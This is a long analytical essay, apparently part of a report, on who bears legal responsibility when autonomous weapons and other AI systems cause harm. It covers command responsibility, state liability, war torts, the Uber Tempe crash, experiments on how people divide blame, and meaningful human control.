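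Command responsibility applies as usual when a person uses an autonomous system to commit a crime. If a sergeant deliberately sends a drone into a crowded market, a captain who knew of the plan and did nothing is as liable as if the sergeant had used a rifle. The prosecutor need not identify the sergeant. Heller cites the Naser Orić case, where the Yugoslav tribunal required only proof that the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. He concludes that autonomy creates a new gap in command responsibility only if a human committed the crime, nobody can identify that person, and that person's group had no military or civilian superior, a combination that should be very rare.

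Some writers would apply the doctrine to the weapon itself. Mako (2026), in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, first concludes that command responsibility fails for such weapons, but later recommends it as a way to hold commanders liable for deploying a system with foreseeable and serious defects. This rule is sensible, but Article 28 covers crimes by "forces" and "subordinates", not defects in equipment. The ICC's judges have little room to read those words more broadly, because Article 22 requires them to construe crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy. States would probably have to amend the treaty to adopt the rule.

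Under the current doctrine of command responsibility, a colonel who should have known that her soldiers were shooting people who had surrendered can go to prison. Oddly, the doctrine does not make her liable for failing to notice that her drones were doing the same thing, however careless she was.

### Charging the commander for the launch

If a drone is only a weapon, the officer who launches it is in the same legal position as one who fires a missile, and a commander who programs it to kill villagers has committed murder. The jurist Paola Gaeta has suggested that such weapons could count as "unwitting intermediaries" through which a person commits a crime, according to Zamani. The Rome Statute covers crimes committed "through another person", whether or not that person is guilty, but a drone isn't a person, so it is probably simpler to treat it as a weapon. Gaeta has also questioned whether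 a prohibited attack caused by a system failure is the user's act.

The mental element is usually the harder thing to prove. Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind:

- **Intent:** the commander launches the drone in order to kill civilians.
- **Knowledge:** killing civilians is not her aim, but she is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.
- **Recklessness:** she is aware of a serious risk that it will happen, and takes that risk without justification.
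- **Negligence:** she is unaware of the risk, but ought to have known about it.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". Its definition of intent includes awareness that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Zamani reads the ICC's decisions in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as confirming that accepting a risk is not enough. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a 2008 decision in the same case for the view that the crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent, which is a narrower test.

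Recklessness can be enough for a conviction outside the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Yugoslav tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and its judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. Heller lists recklessness among the states of mind that make the user of an autonomous weapon guilty, but he adds in a footnote that this holds only sometimes under customary law and that the Rome Statute excludes it outside command responsibility. A commander who knowingly takes a risk with a bad drone is the most realistic defendant in this area, and the ICC probably couldn't convict her.

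Suppose a drone attacks a civilian lorry by mistake in 2% of its flights. A commander who launches it once takes a risk, but she doesn't know that civilians will die. Over 100 flights, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and over 300 flights it is above 99%. She can then be almost certain that her campaign will hit civilians, although she knows only of a 2% risk for each launch. That near-certainty may not be enough to convict her, because prosecutors generally have to prove the mental element for particular attacks. Even if an attacker foresees that a strike on a real military target will also kill bystanders, the strike is a war crime under the Rome Statute only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

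Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence when it removes the mental element of the crime. In Heller's example, a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he sincerely mistakes it for an enemy tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The same applies to a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters.

### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

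Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), part of the campaign against autonomous weapons, argued that such weapons would leave nobody criminally accountable, either directly or through command responsibility. Heller accepts that some machine errors will be nobody's crime, but he replies that the law also excuses deaths caused when bombs drift in unexpected wind, missiles malfunction, or frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. He argues that an accountability gap is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they would make unaccountable errors more often than human soldiers do.

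Invented figures can illustrate this test. In 1,000 attacks, human soldiers wrongly kill civilians 40 times; 10 of these killings are crimes and 30 are honest mistakes. In the same number of attacks, autonomous weapons wrongly kill civilians 20 times, with one crime and 19 errors that nobody foresaw. The share of wrongful killings for which no one is criminally liable rises from 75% to 95%, but their number falls from 30 to 19. Heller would count this as an improvement, and people who live near the fighting would probably agree. But if the army then doubles the number of attacks because no soldiers are at risk, there will be 38 such killings, more than the 30 when soldiers carried out the attacks.

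Heller also thinks that the large number of people behind an autonomous weapon may make convictions easier, because a prosecutor needs only one person with a guilty mind. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer knew from testing, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But if the officer is innocent, it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a programmer who merely lets a flawed product be released has no such purpose. Heller's argument is stronger for repeated failures. An operator who keeps using a weapon that has already behaved unlawfully can hardly plead ignorance, although at the ICC the prosecutor would still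 have to prove more than recklessness.

Bo disputes the comparison, arguing that armies mostly use AI in combination with people, so it is often impossible to separate human errors from machine errors. For example, a programmer's choice of training data may lead the software to nominate the wrong man, and a tired analyst may then approve the nomination because it looks like the last fifty. Heller's test also lacks a baseline, because nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets.

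Bo's deeper objection is that he takes the existing gap for granted. The law excuses so many mistakes partly because its drafters were concerned with intended harm, and partly because governments have had little will to investigate the rest. Bo draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels innocent. The targeting specialist thinks the commander pressed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks she relied on sound intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the system, and AI adds more people and steps to that system.

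Bo expects the law to move towards punishing failures to supervise, and towards mental elements based on knowledge and on foreseeable risk. She also warns that courts could then blame the nearest drone operator, just as investigators and the public kept blaming the pilot in some aviation accidents after automation had taken over much of the flying. These are still predictions, since by Bo's account nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

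In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) grants that the missing statistics are a legitimate concern, though he points to psychological experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy. He stresses that machines and soldiers should be compared in one kind of combat at a time. Machines may soon do better than people at sea or in the air, but perhaps never in dense cities, and the state that wants to use the weapon has to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. This demanding condition makes Bo's point about statistics more damaging, because a state that has never measured its soldiers' errors can't show that its machines make fewer. Heller does not return to accountability in the rejoinder.

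Heller seems right that the gap is no reason to ban a weapon that actually kills fewer civilians, and Bo seems right that the size of the gap is a choice. The Rome Statute already punishes military commanders for negligence about their soldiers, so punishing them for negligence about their weapons would not be foreign to the law of war crimes. But officers could then be punished for one bad judgment made under pressure. A sensible reform would therefore punish only gross negligence, and only in people who had the authority and the time to check.

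### State responsibility and war torts

Criminal courts try individuals, but a state can also be legally responsible for a strike. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, to the state. The UN's International Law Commission wrote the Articles, and courts widely treat them as a statement of customary law. If an army launches a drone, the state has carried out the attack, regardless of what the software did after launch.

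Mako doubts that it is so simple, and thinks that unpredictable actions without specific human direction are difficult to attribute to a state. Malik and colleagues answer convincingly that this difficulty comes from Article 8, which covers people outside the state's own organs, such as foreign rebels, and requires the state to have directed or controlled the particular operation. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping the Contra rebels, and even selecting their targets, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. The Article 8 test does not apply to a government's own army, so the prosecutor's problem of the machine's missing state of mind does not arise. The Rome Statute leaves this law intact, since Article 25 provides that its rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states.

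Attribution establishes whose act it was, but not whether the act was unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what counts as feasible depends partly on what a reasonable commander would have done. An army that took all feasible precautions and still killed civilians by accident may have broken no rule. If there was a breach, the state owes reparation, usually to another state rather than to the victims. Obtaining it can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over its conduct in the Congo war, and the International Court of Justice did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022.

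States sometimes compensate victims' families without admitting a breach of law. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an advanced automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability.

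The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants to make such payments mandatory. She borrows from domestic law, which punishes crimes and requires compensation for torts, or civil wrongs. A driver who injures a pedestrian may owe damages without having committed a crime. Crootof would create "war torts" alongside war crimes, requiring states to pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict even without proof that anyone was at fault. She first proposed the idea for autonomous weapons and later extended it to war in general, including harm from lawful attacks.

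War torts would help victims whom criminal law can't, and they might also make weapons safer. Suppose a type of drone wrongly kills five civilians a year, and a better sensor costing $1 million a year would halve that number. If the state must pay $500,000 for each death, the sensor saves it $1.25 million a year in compensation and is worth buying. If the state must pay only $100,000, the sensor saves $250,000, and a government that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. Deterrence therefore depends on the amount of compensation, and a low amount could come to look like a fee for killing people. Compensation also doesn't express condemnation, which is much of what the relatives of murdered people want from a trial.

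No war-tort regime exists, and creating one would be difficult because states would have to agree to it against their own financial interest. Mako notes that state immunity, which generally protects a state from being sued in another country's courts, often blocks victims' claims. Even if a case proceeds, the army may classify the weapon's design and training data, though a claimant would need much less of this evidence under a no-fault rule.

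### One strike under each set of rules

On a colonel's orders, a captain launches a munition at night, with humans out of the loop, to destroy army lorries along ten kilometres of road. It hits a bus and kills 14 civilians. Who is liable depends on some further facts, and there are four versions:

- *Unforeseeable error:* thorough tests had revealed no problem with buses.
- *Unread warning:* the manufacturer had warned the army that at night the software takes one bus in 20 for a lorry, but the colonel never opened the report and the captain never received it.
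- *Accepted risk:* the colonel read the report, knew that evacuation buses used the road, and ordered the launch without telling the captain.
- *Deliberate attack:* the captain saw the bus on a reconnaissance feed and aimed the munition at it. The colonel had already ignored two reports that the captain fired on civilians.

| Route | Unforeseeable error | Unread warning | Accepted risk | Deliberate attack |
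| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command responsibility (Article 28) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The colonel |
| Direct charge at the ICC | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody | The captain |
| Direct charge under customary law | Nobody | Nobody | The colonel, if recklessness is enough | The captain |
| State responsibility | Probably nobody | Probably the state | The state | The state |
| War torts (only a proposal) | The state | The state | The state | The state |

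Command responsibility makes the colonel liable only for the deliberate attack, where the munition's autonomy makes no difference. For the accepted risk, whether he is convicted depends largely on which court tries him. With the unread warning, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions, because its army had the information even though the colonel hadn't read it. He goes free, although he was careless and 14 people died. If the warning had been about the captain's men instead of the munition, and they had then murdered the passengers, he could have gone to prison for failing to open the report.

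## Dividing responsibility among operator, commander, developer and organisation

When an autonomous system causes harm, at least four parties could usually be held responsible: the operator who watched the system, the commander or manager who deployed it, the developer who built it, and the organisation that ran the activity. To choose among them, it helps to ask who could have prevented the harm and whose behaviour would change if the law made them liable.

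The party best able to prevent harm may not be the one most influenced by liability or best able to pay victims. An operator can often stop a single action if she notices the danger in time, but fear of punishment may not keep her alert after hours without incident. A commander can decide not to use the system in a particular place, and liability could make him ask more questions before he uses it. A developer can remove a fault from every copy of the system at once. The organisation decides how many people watch the system, how long their shifts are and which product to buy, and it usually has the money to pay victims.

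### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a collision but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

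The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The company could check its operators' behaviour on video but rarely did. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that normally works.

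The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge.

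*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and introduced the term for situations in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, a network of ethnographers, summarises the idea.

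Tempe fits the description only partly. Vasquez had more than a little control, since she could have watched the road but chose to stream a television show. But Uber could also have prevented the death, and more reliably. It later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Liability was also likely to change more at Uber than among its operators. A conviction might persuade other operators to put their phones away, but it wouldn't add a second operator or improve the car's braking. Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time, although it never faced charges. The case shows that most of the useful changes were ones only the company could make, but not that prosecuting it was necessary, since the investigation, the settlement and Arizona's ban on its tests may have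 been pressure enough.

### How people divide blame

Recent experiments suggest that ordinary people often blame a human more for a team's error when the teammate is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a harmful error, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's teammate was either another human or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which member had made the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. They did so even when asked to imagine being the human. In one study, they rated their own responsibility at about 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Participants seem to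 have reasoned that the AI had less autonomy, so the human must have had the real choice. The researchers did not register the studies in advance, but all four found more responsibility assigned to the human when the teammate was an AI system.

More automation can also reduce the blame placed on the human. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes work by Zhai and colleagues, who found that people assign less responsibility to humans as vehicles become more automated, partly because they think the humans have less control. Blame also depends on who carries out the act. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human or an AI system told the other to make money, and the recipient independently decided to hack banks. Participants placed more blame on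 the one that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI.

People who do blame the machine create a different problem, because a court can't make it pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm from AI, such as the deletion of a business's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

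In the first round, one participant assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, although one might expect it to answer for its own system. If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share from the compensation, the victim would receive $15,000 less under the second division.

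In 71 of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share moved to the victim or the user, partly because the other shares tend to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27%), which is the better measure of unfairness to victims and users. The participants were online volunteers who decided alone, and a jury that discussed the case might do better.

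Operators may not feel responsible for the outcomes assigned to them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last situation always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. An organisation may therefore count on an overseer to take responsibility when, because of how her screen is designed, she believes she has none. Adding a useless second button would be a poor remedy, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

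### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Economists and lawyers have a way to divide responsibility that doesn't depend on these intuitions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The developer can cut the chance to 4% by spending 20, and the operator can cut it to 9% by spending 30.

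| Who takes the precaution | Its cost | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The operator | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| The developer | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If only the operator is liable, she takes no precautions, because she would have to spend 30 to reduce the expected loss by 10. The developer takes none either, because he doesn't bear the loss, so the expected cost stays at 100. If the developer is liable, he spends 20 to reduce the expected loss by 60, and the total expected cost, including his spending, falls to 60.

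Punishing the operator more harshly makes things worse. If punishment raises her cost from an accident from 1,000 to 4,000, the precaution saves her 40, so she spends 30 on it. The total cost to everyone, including her but excluding the punishment, is then 120, more than if she had done nothing. Courts and armies that respond to each accident by punishing the operator more severely may be encouraging precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

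An operator who is liable could also pay the developer to fix the system. Any payment between 20 and 60 would leave them both better off, so in theory it might not matter much which of them is liable. But the operator would have to know that the fix exists, and drone operators and warehouse supervisors don't negotiate with software companies. An army or a large employer can, which is a reason to make the organisation liable when the developer can't be held liable.

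The principle is harder to apply in real cases than in an invented example. Nobody knows beforehand that a precaution will cut a risk from 10% to 4%, and the cheapest avoider may be different for each kind of failure. For a classification error it is probably the developer, and for operator exhaustion it is probably the organisation. The principle also does not show who deserves blame.

### The protection of US military contractors

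American law weakens this incentive for military equipment. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia during training, and the co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court used the case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), to set out what lawyers call the government contractor defence. A contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

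1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met those specifications;
3. the contractor warned the government of any dangers in its use that the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that the government should decide how to trade off safety against combat effectiveness in military design, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government anyway. A separate line of cases protects contractors from some claims about combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The relatives had sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's air-defence system. Later courts disagreed about how far this wartime protection extends.

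In the worked example, a protected developer saves his 20 and the expected cost goes back to 100. The third condition helps a little, because a developer who knows about the fault has to report it, and the government can then pay for the repair. Whether the government pays depends on what accidents cost it, and US law generally prevents soldiers from suing it for injuries in service and foreign civilians from suing it for harm in combat. The condition also covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a company that tests its product less has less to report. Contractors still have other reasons to be careful, above all the hope of another contract.

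The government contractor defence may protect developers of learning software less well than helicopter manufacturers, because it depends on the government having approved reasonably precise specifications. A government can approve the design of a hatch from a drawing. If it approves a target of 95% accuracy, it is unclear whether it has also approved reasonably precise specifications for the behaviour that leads to errors in the other 5% of cases.

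### One commander, or the whole organisation

Hathaway and Khan described how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The case for keeping one named commander answerable starts from this problem, since a person who must answer for the result has a reason to find out how all the steps fit together. Filler compares this to the US Navy's practice of relieving a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. He would also let a commander delegate lethal decisions to a system only if she can explain when it is reliable.

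This works for accountability, but less well for compensation, which few officers could afford. It also doesn't settle whether the officer deserves blame, just as signing for a weapon in advance doesn't. If an army punishes her for a fault that the developer hid from her, she becomes the moral crumple zone in place of someone a few ranks below her.

Organisational liability without fault deals with compensation. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them properly. Nguyen and colleagues note that the same rule for AI systems would stop companies from escaping liability by replacing staff with software. Strict product liability is similar, because the victim must show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American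 state has adopted a strict liability rule for AI products. (War torts would extend liability without fault to states at war.)

Strict liability spares victims from having to find the guilty person inside a large organisation, and it encourages precautions that a court would never have thought to demand. It also makes it harder to blame the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the paper warns that strict liability could deter organisations from using AI agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk. A company that pays for every accident as a routine expense may also never ask its managers to explain what happened.

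Filler proposes dividing responsibility among all the parties, with developers responsible for foreseeable design faults, operators for judgment in context, commanders for authorising the system and states for the rules. But responsibility that everyone shares can end up with nobody, as the worked example shows. Suppose the law makes the operator bear 40% of any loss, the organisation 30% and the developer 30%. The developer's precaution still costs 20 but now saves him only 18, so he no longer takes it. He would need to bear more than a third of the loss for the precaution to save him money. If each party owes only its own share and the operator has no money, the victim recovers only 600 of her 1,000.

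The law can avoid much of this by letting the victim collect the full amount from any one party, who can then recover the rest from the others. Many American states allow this only against a defendant whose share of fault is large enough. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the state's threshold was 60%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the court added the two shares, so the employer was liable for the full amount. Adding an autonomous system's share to the organisation's in the same way would keep the organisation from using its own software to reduce its responsibility.

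It is probably better to share the tasks but make one party answerable for each question of responsibility. One commander would explain the decision. The organisation would compensate the victim, then recover the money from the developer if the fault was in the product. An operator who ignored a clear warning would still deserve blame.

### Sign-off, logs and stated limits

These arrangements depend on evidence of who decided what. The simplest way to record this is a named sign-off. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, proposes a spoken version for strikes that software recommends. The operator would state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any doubts about the data's source, and the commander would acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. Above a set level of risk to civilians, a second officer would also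 have to agree. In the article's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for that situation.

The spoken exchange is more useful than a signature alone because it gives the commander some knowledge of what she will have to answer for, though not much. For example, she can't tell from a confidence score of 0.94 whether anyone tested the model in similar terrain. If she has no practical power to refuse, her signature mainly helps investigators find someone to blame.

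A decision log records what the system proposed, the data it used, the software version, what the human did and how long they took. Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs but distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability. Blycha and colleagues similarly point out that technical protocols for AI agents can establish that someone authorised an agent but not who is legally responsible for it. The log therefore needs to include a name with each authorisation.

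Logs can also distort the search for responsibility, because an organisation that logs only its operators will find mostly operators' errors. The camera in the Tempe car recorded almost to the second where Vasquez was looking, but it could not record why managers had removed her colleague. Organisations should keep equally good records of decisions about staffing, testing and purchasing, including the names of the people who made them.

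The developer is responsible for stating the system's limits in writing, including the conditions in which it was reliable in tests, its known errors and the changes that would make the tests out of date. The Cove suggests that armies consider a fresh legal review whenever the developer updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a targeting tool. Clear limits make later disputes easier to settle, because a commander who exceeds them has taken the risk knowingly, and a developer who leaves out a known fault can't claim that the user accepted it.

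A developer can write limits that nobody could follow, such as a rule that the operator must watch the screen for eight hours without a break. Buyers should test such rules with their own staff before signing the contract, and reject any that ordinary operators can't follow.

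## Meaningful human control and the official standards

A developer's written limits on a weapon are useful only if the people who deploy it can keep it within them. Diplomats and philosophers call this meaningful human control, the standard that humans must have enough influence over a system that its actions reflect their reasons and can be traced to them. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013 and asked for such control over every individual attack.

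The worry behind the phrase, according to *Meaningful Human Command*, was that autonomous weapons might range over a wide area for a long time with no supervisor to turn to. Governments and scholars have never settled on one definition, but most versions share four elements:

- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
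- The weapon is predictable and reliable, and its makers have tested it thoroughly.
- A system of accountability covers the weapon from design to disposal.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to explain what makes control meaningful. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. A driver who would have stayed at home if he had heard that the road was icy has this kind of control. A man with a compulsion to drive, who would have gone anyway, does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory to machines and arrived at two conditions:

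- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that these people would have good reason not to attack, the system doesn't attack.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for the results.

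The "system" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. A human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The reviewer with 96 seconds per proposal is in the loop, but most of the strikes she approves would go ahead whether or not there was a good reason to refuse them, so the system does not meet the tracking condition. A weapon that nobody can recall might still meet both conditions if people chose its limits well.

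The account is less clear about whose reasons count when they conflict. A designer may want a drone to break off whenever its software's confidence is low, while the commander wants it to attack because the target is shelling her troops. Both have moral reasons, and the drone can't respond fully to both.

### A loitering munition over a valley

In a hypothetical case, a captain launches a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target, over a valley of 20 square kilometres. It can attack one type of rocket launcher for 30 minutes, then disarms itself and crashes. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so nobody can call it back. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the user of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, when or where. Whether the munition still tracks the captain's reasons depends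 on what happens after launch.

| Event after launch | Reason not to attack | What the munition does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The launcher drives out of the valley | The captain hasn't checked the area beyond | Lets it go |
| A launcher arrives after 40 minutes | Her information is out of date | Has already crashed |
| A lorry carrying pipes drives past | It is a civilian vehicle | Usually ignores it |
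| A family shelters beside the launcher | The attack would probably kill them | Attacks |
| The launcher's crew surrenders | They are no longer lawful targets | Attacks |

The munition fails to track in the last two rows because its sensors don't register the facts that matter. Limiting the area and the time window makes such failures less likely, though it doesn't improve the sensors. Suppose civilians come near a launcher at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance of at least one such approach in a 30-minute window is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. In a six-hour window it is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. The captain has much better control over the shorter flight, even though the software is the same.

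The relevant period starts when someone last looked at the valley. If the captain's reconnaissance was 20 minutes old at launch, like the sighting of the tank formation in the case that Just Security describes, her information is up to 50 minutes old by the end of the window and the chance rises to about 8%. A rule that limits only the flight time doesn't account for the age of the reconnaissance. The tracking condition shows which changes improve control, but it sets no threshold, so it doesn't establish whether 5% or 8% is acceptable.

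The captain meets the tracing condition if she has trained with the munition, knows that it can't recognise a surrender, and chose the valley partly because few people live there. But suppose a duty officer launches it instead, copying the area and time from the previous day's order. Tracing then fails, even though the munition flies exactly as before, because the officer knows the valley but not the munition's blind spots, and the engineers who know about the blind spots have never heard of the valley.

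Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN talks in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. The claim is plausible for blame but too strong for accountability, since an army can still make a duty officer explain a launch he did not meaningfully control and dismiss him for it.

### Judgment instead of control

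U.S. policy requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it avoids the word "control". This standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which does not require a human in the loop or on the loop.

American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Mako and Al-Thani explain that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and the function within a weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones, for example, may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city. At the UN talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The delegation argues that existing law already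 requires human judgment where it matters most, that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable anyway.

A person can exercise judgment over a strike without having control of it. If the captain studies the valley carefully, and a software fault then sends the munition ten kilometres outside it, she has exercised good-faith judgment and care but had no control over the strike. The American wording concerns the state of mind of the person who launches the weapon, while tracking also concerns what the weapon then does.

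The rest of the directive does cover the weapon's behaviour. Systems must complete an engagement within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and must otherwise stop or get further input from an operator. They must be tested realistically against an adaptive enemy, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. These rules support both tracking and tracing, and they are more useful than the famous phrase because an engineer can check whether a weapon meets them.

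Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only objects as targets. The captain's munition searches for launchers and has no working supervision, so it would need the full review.

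The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about the beginning of September, to review and update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision.

### The targeting doctrine and the Senate's bill

Before the memorandum, the Pentagon had changed its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to attack. It approved the new version in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes a move from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

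The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, and the doctrine anticipates that the practice will end.

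The Senate Armed Services Committee moved towards more specific rules in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what systems must have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system;
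- a way to intervene or end the action, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

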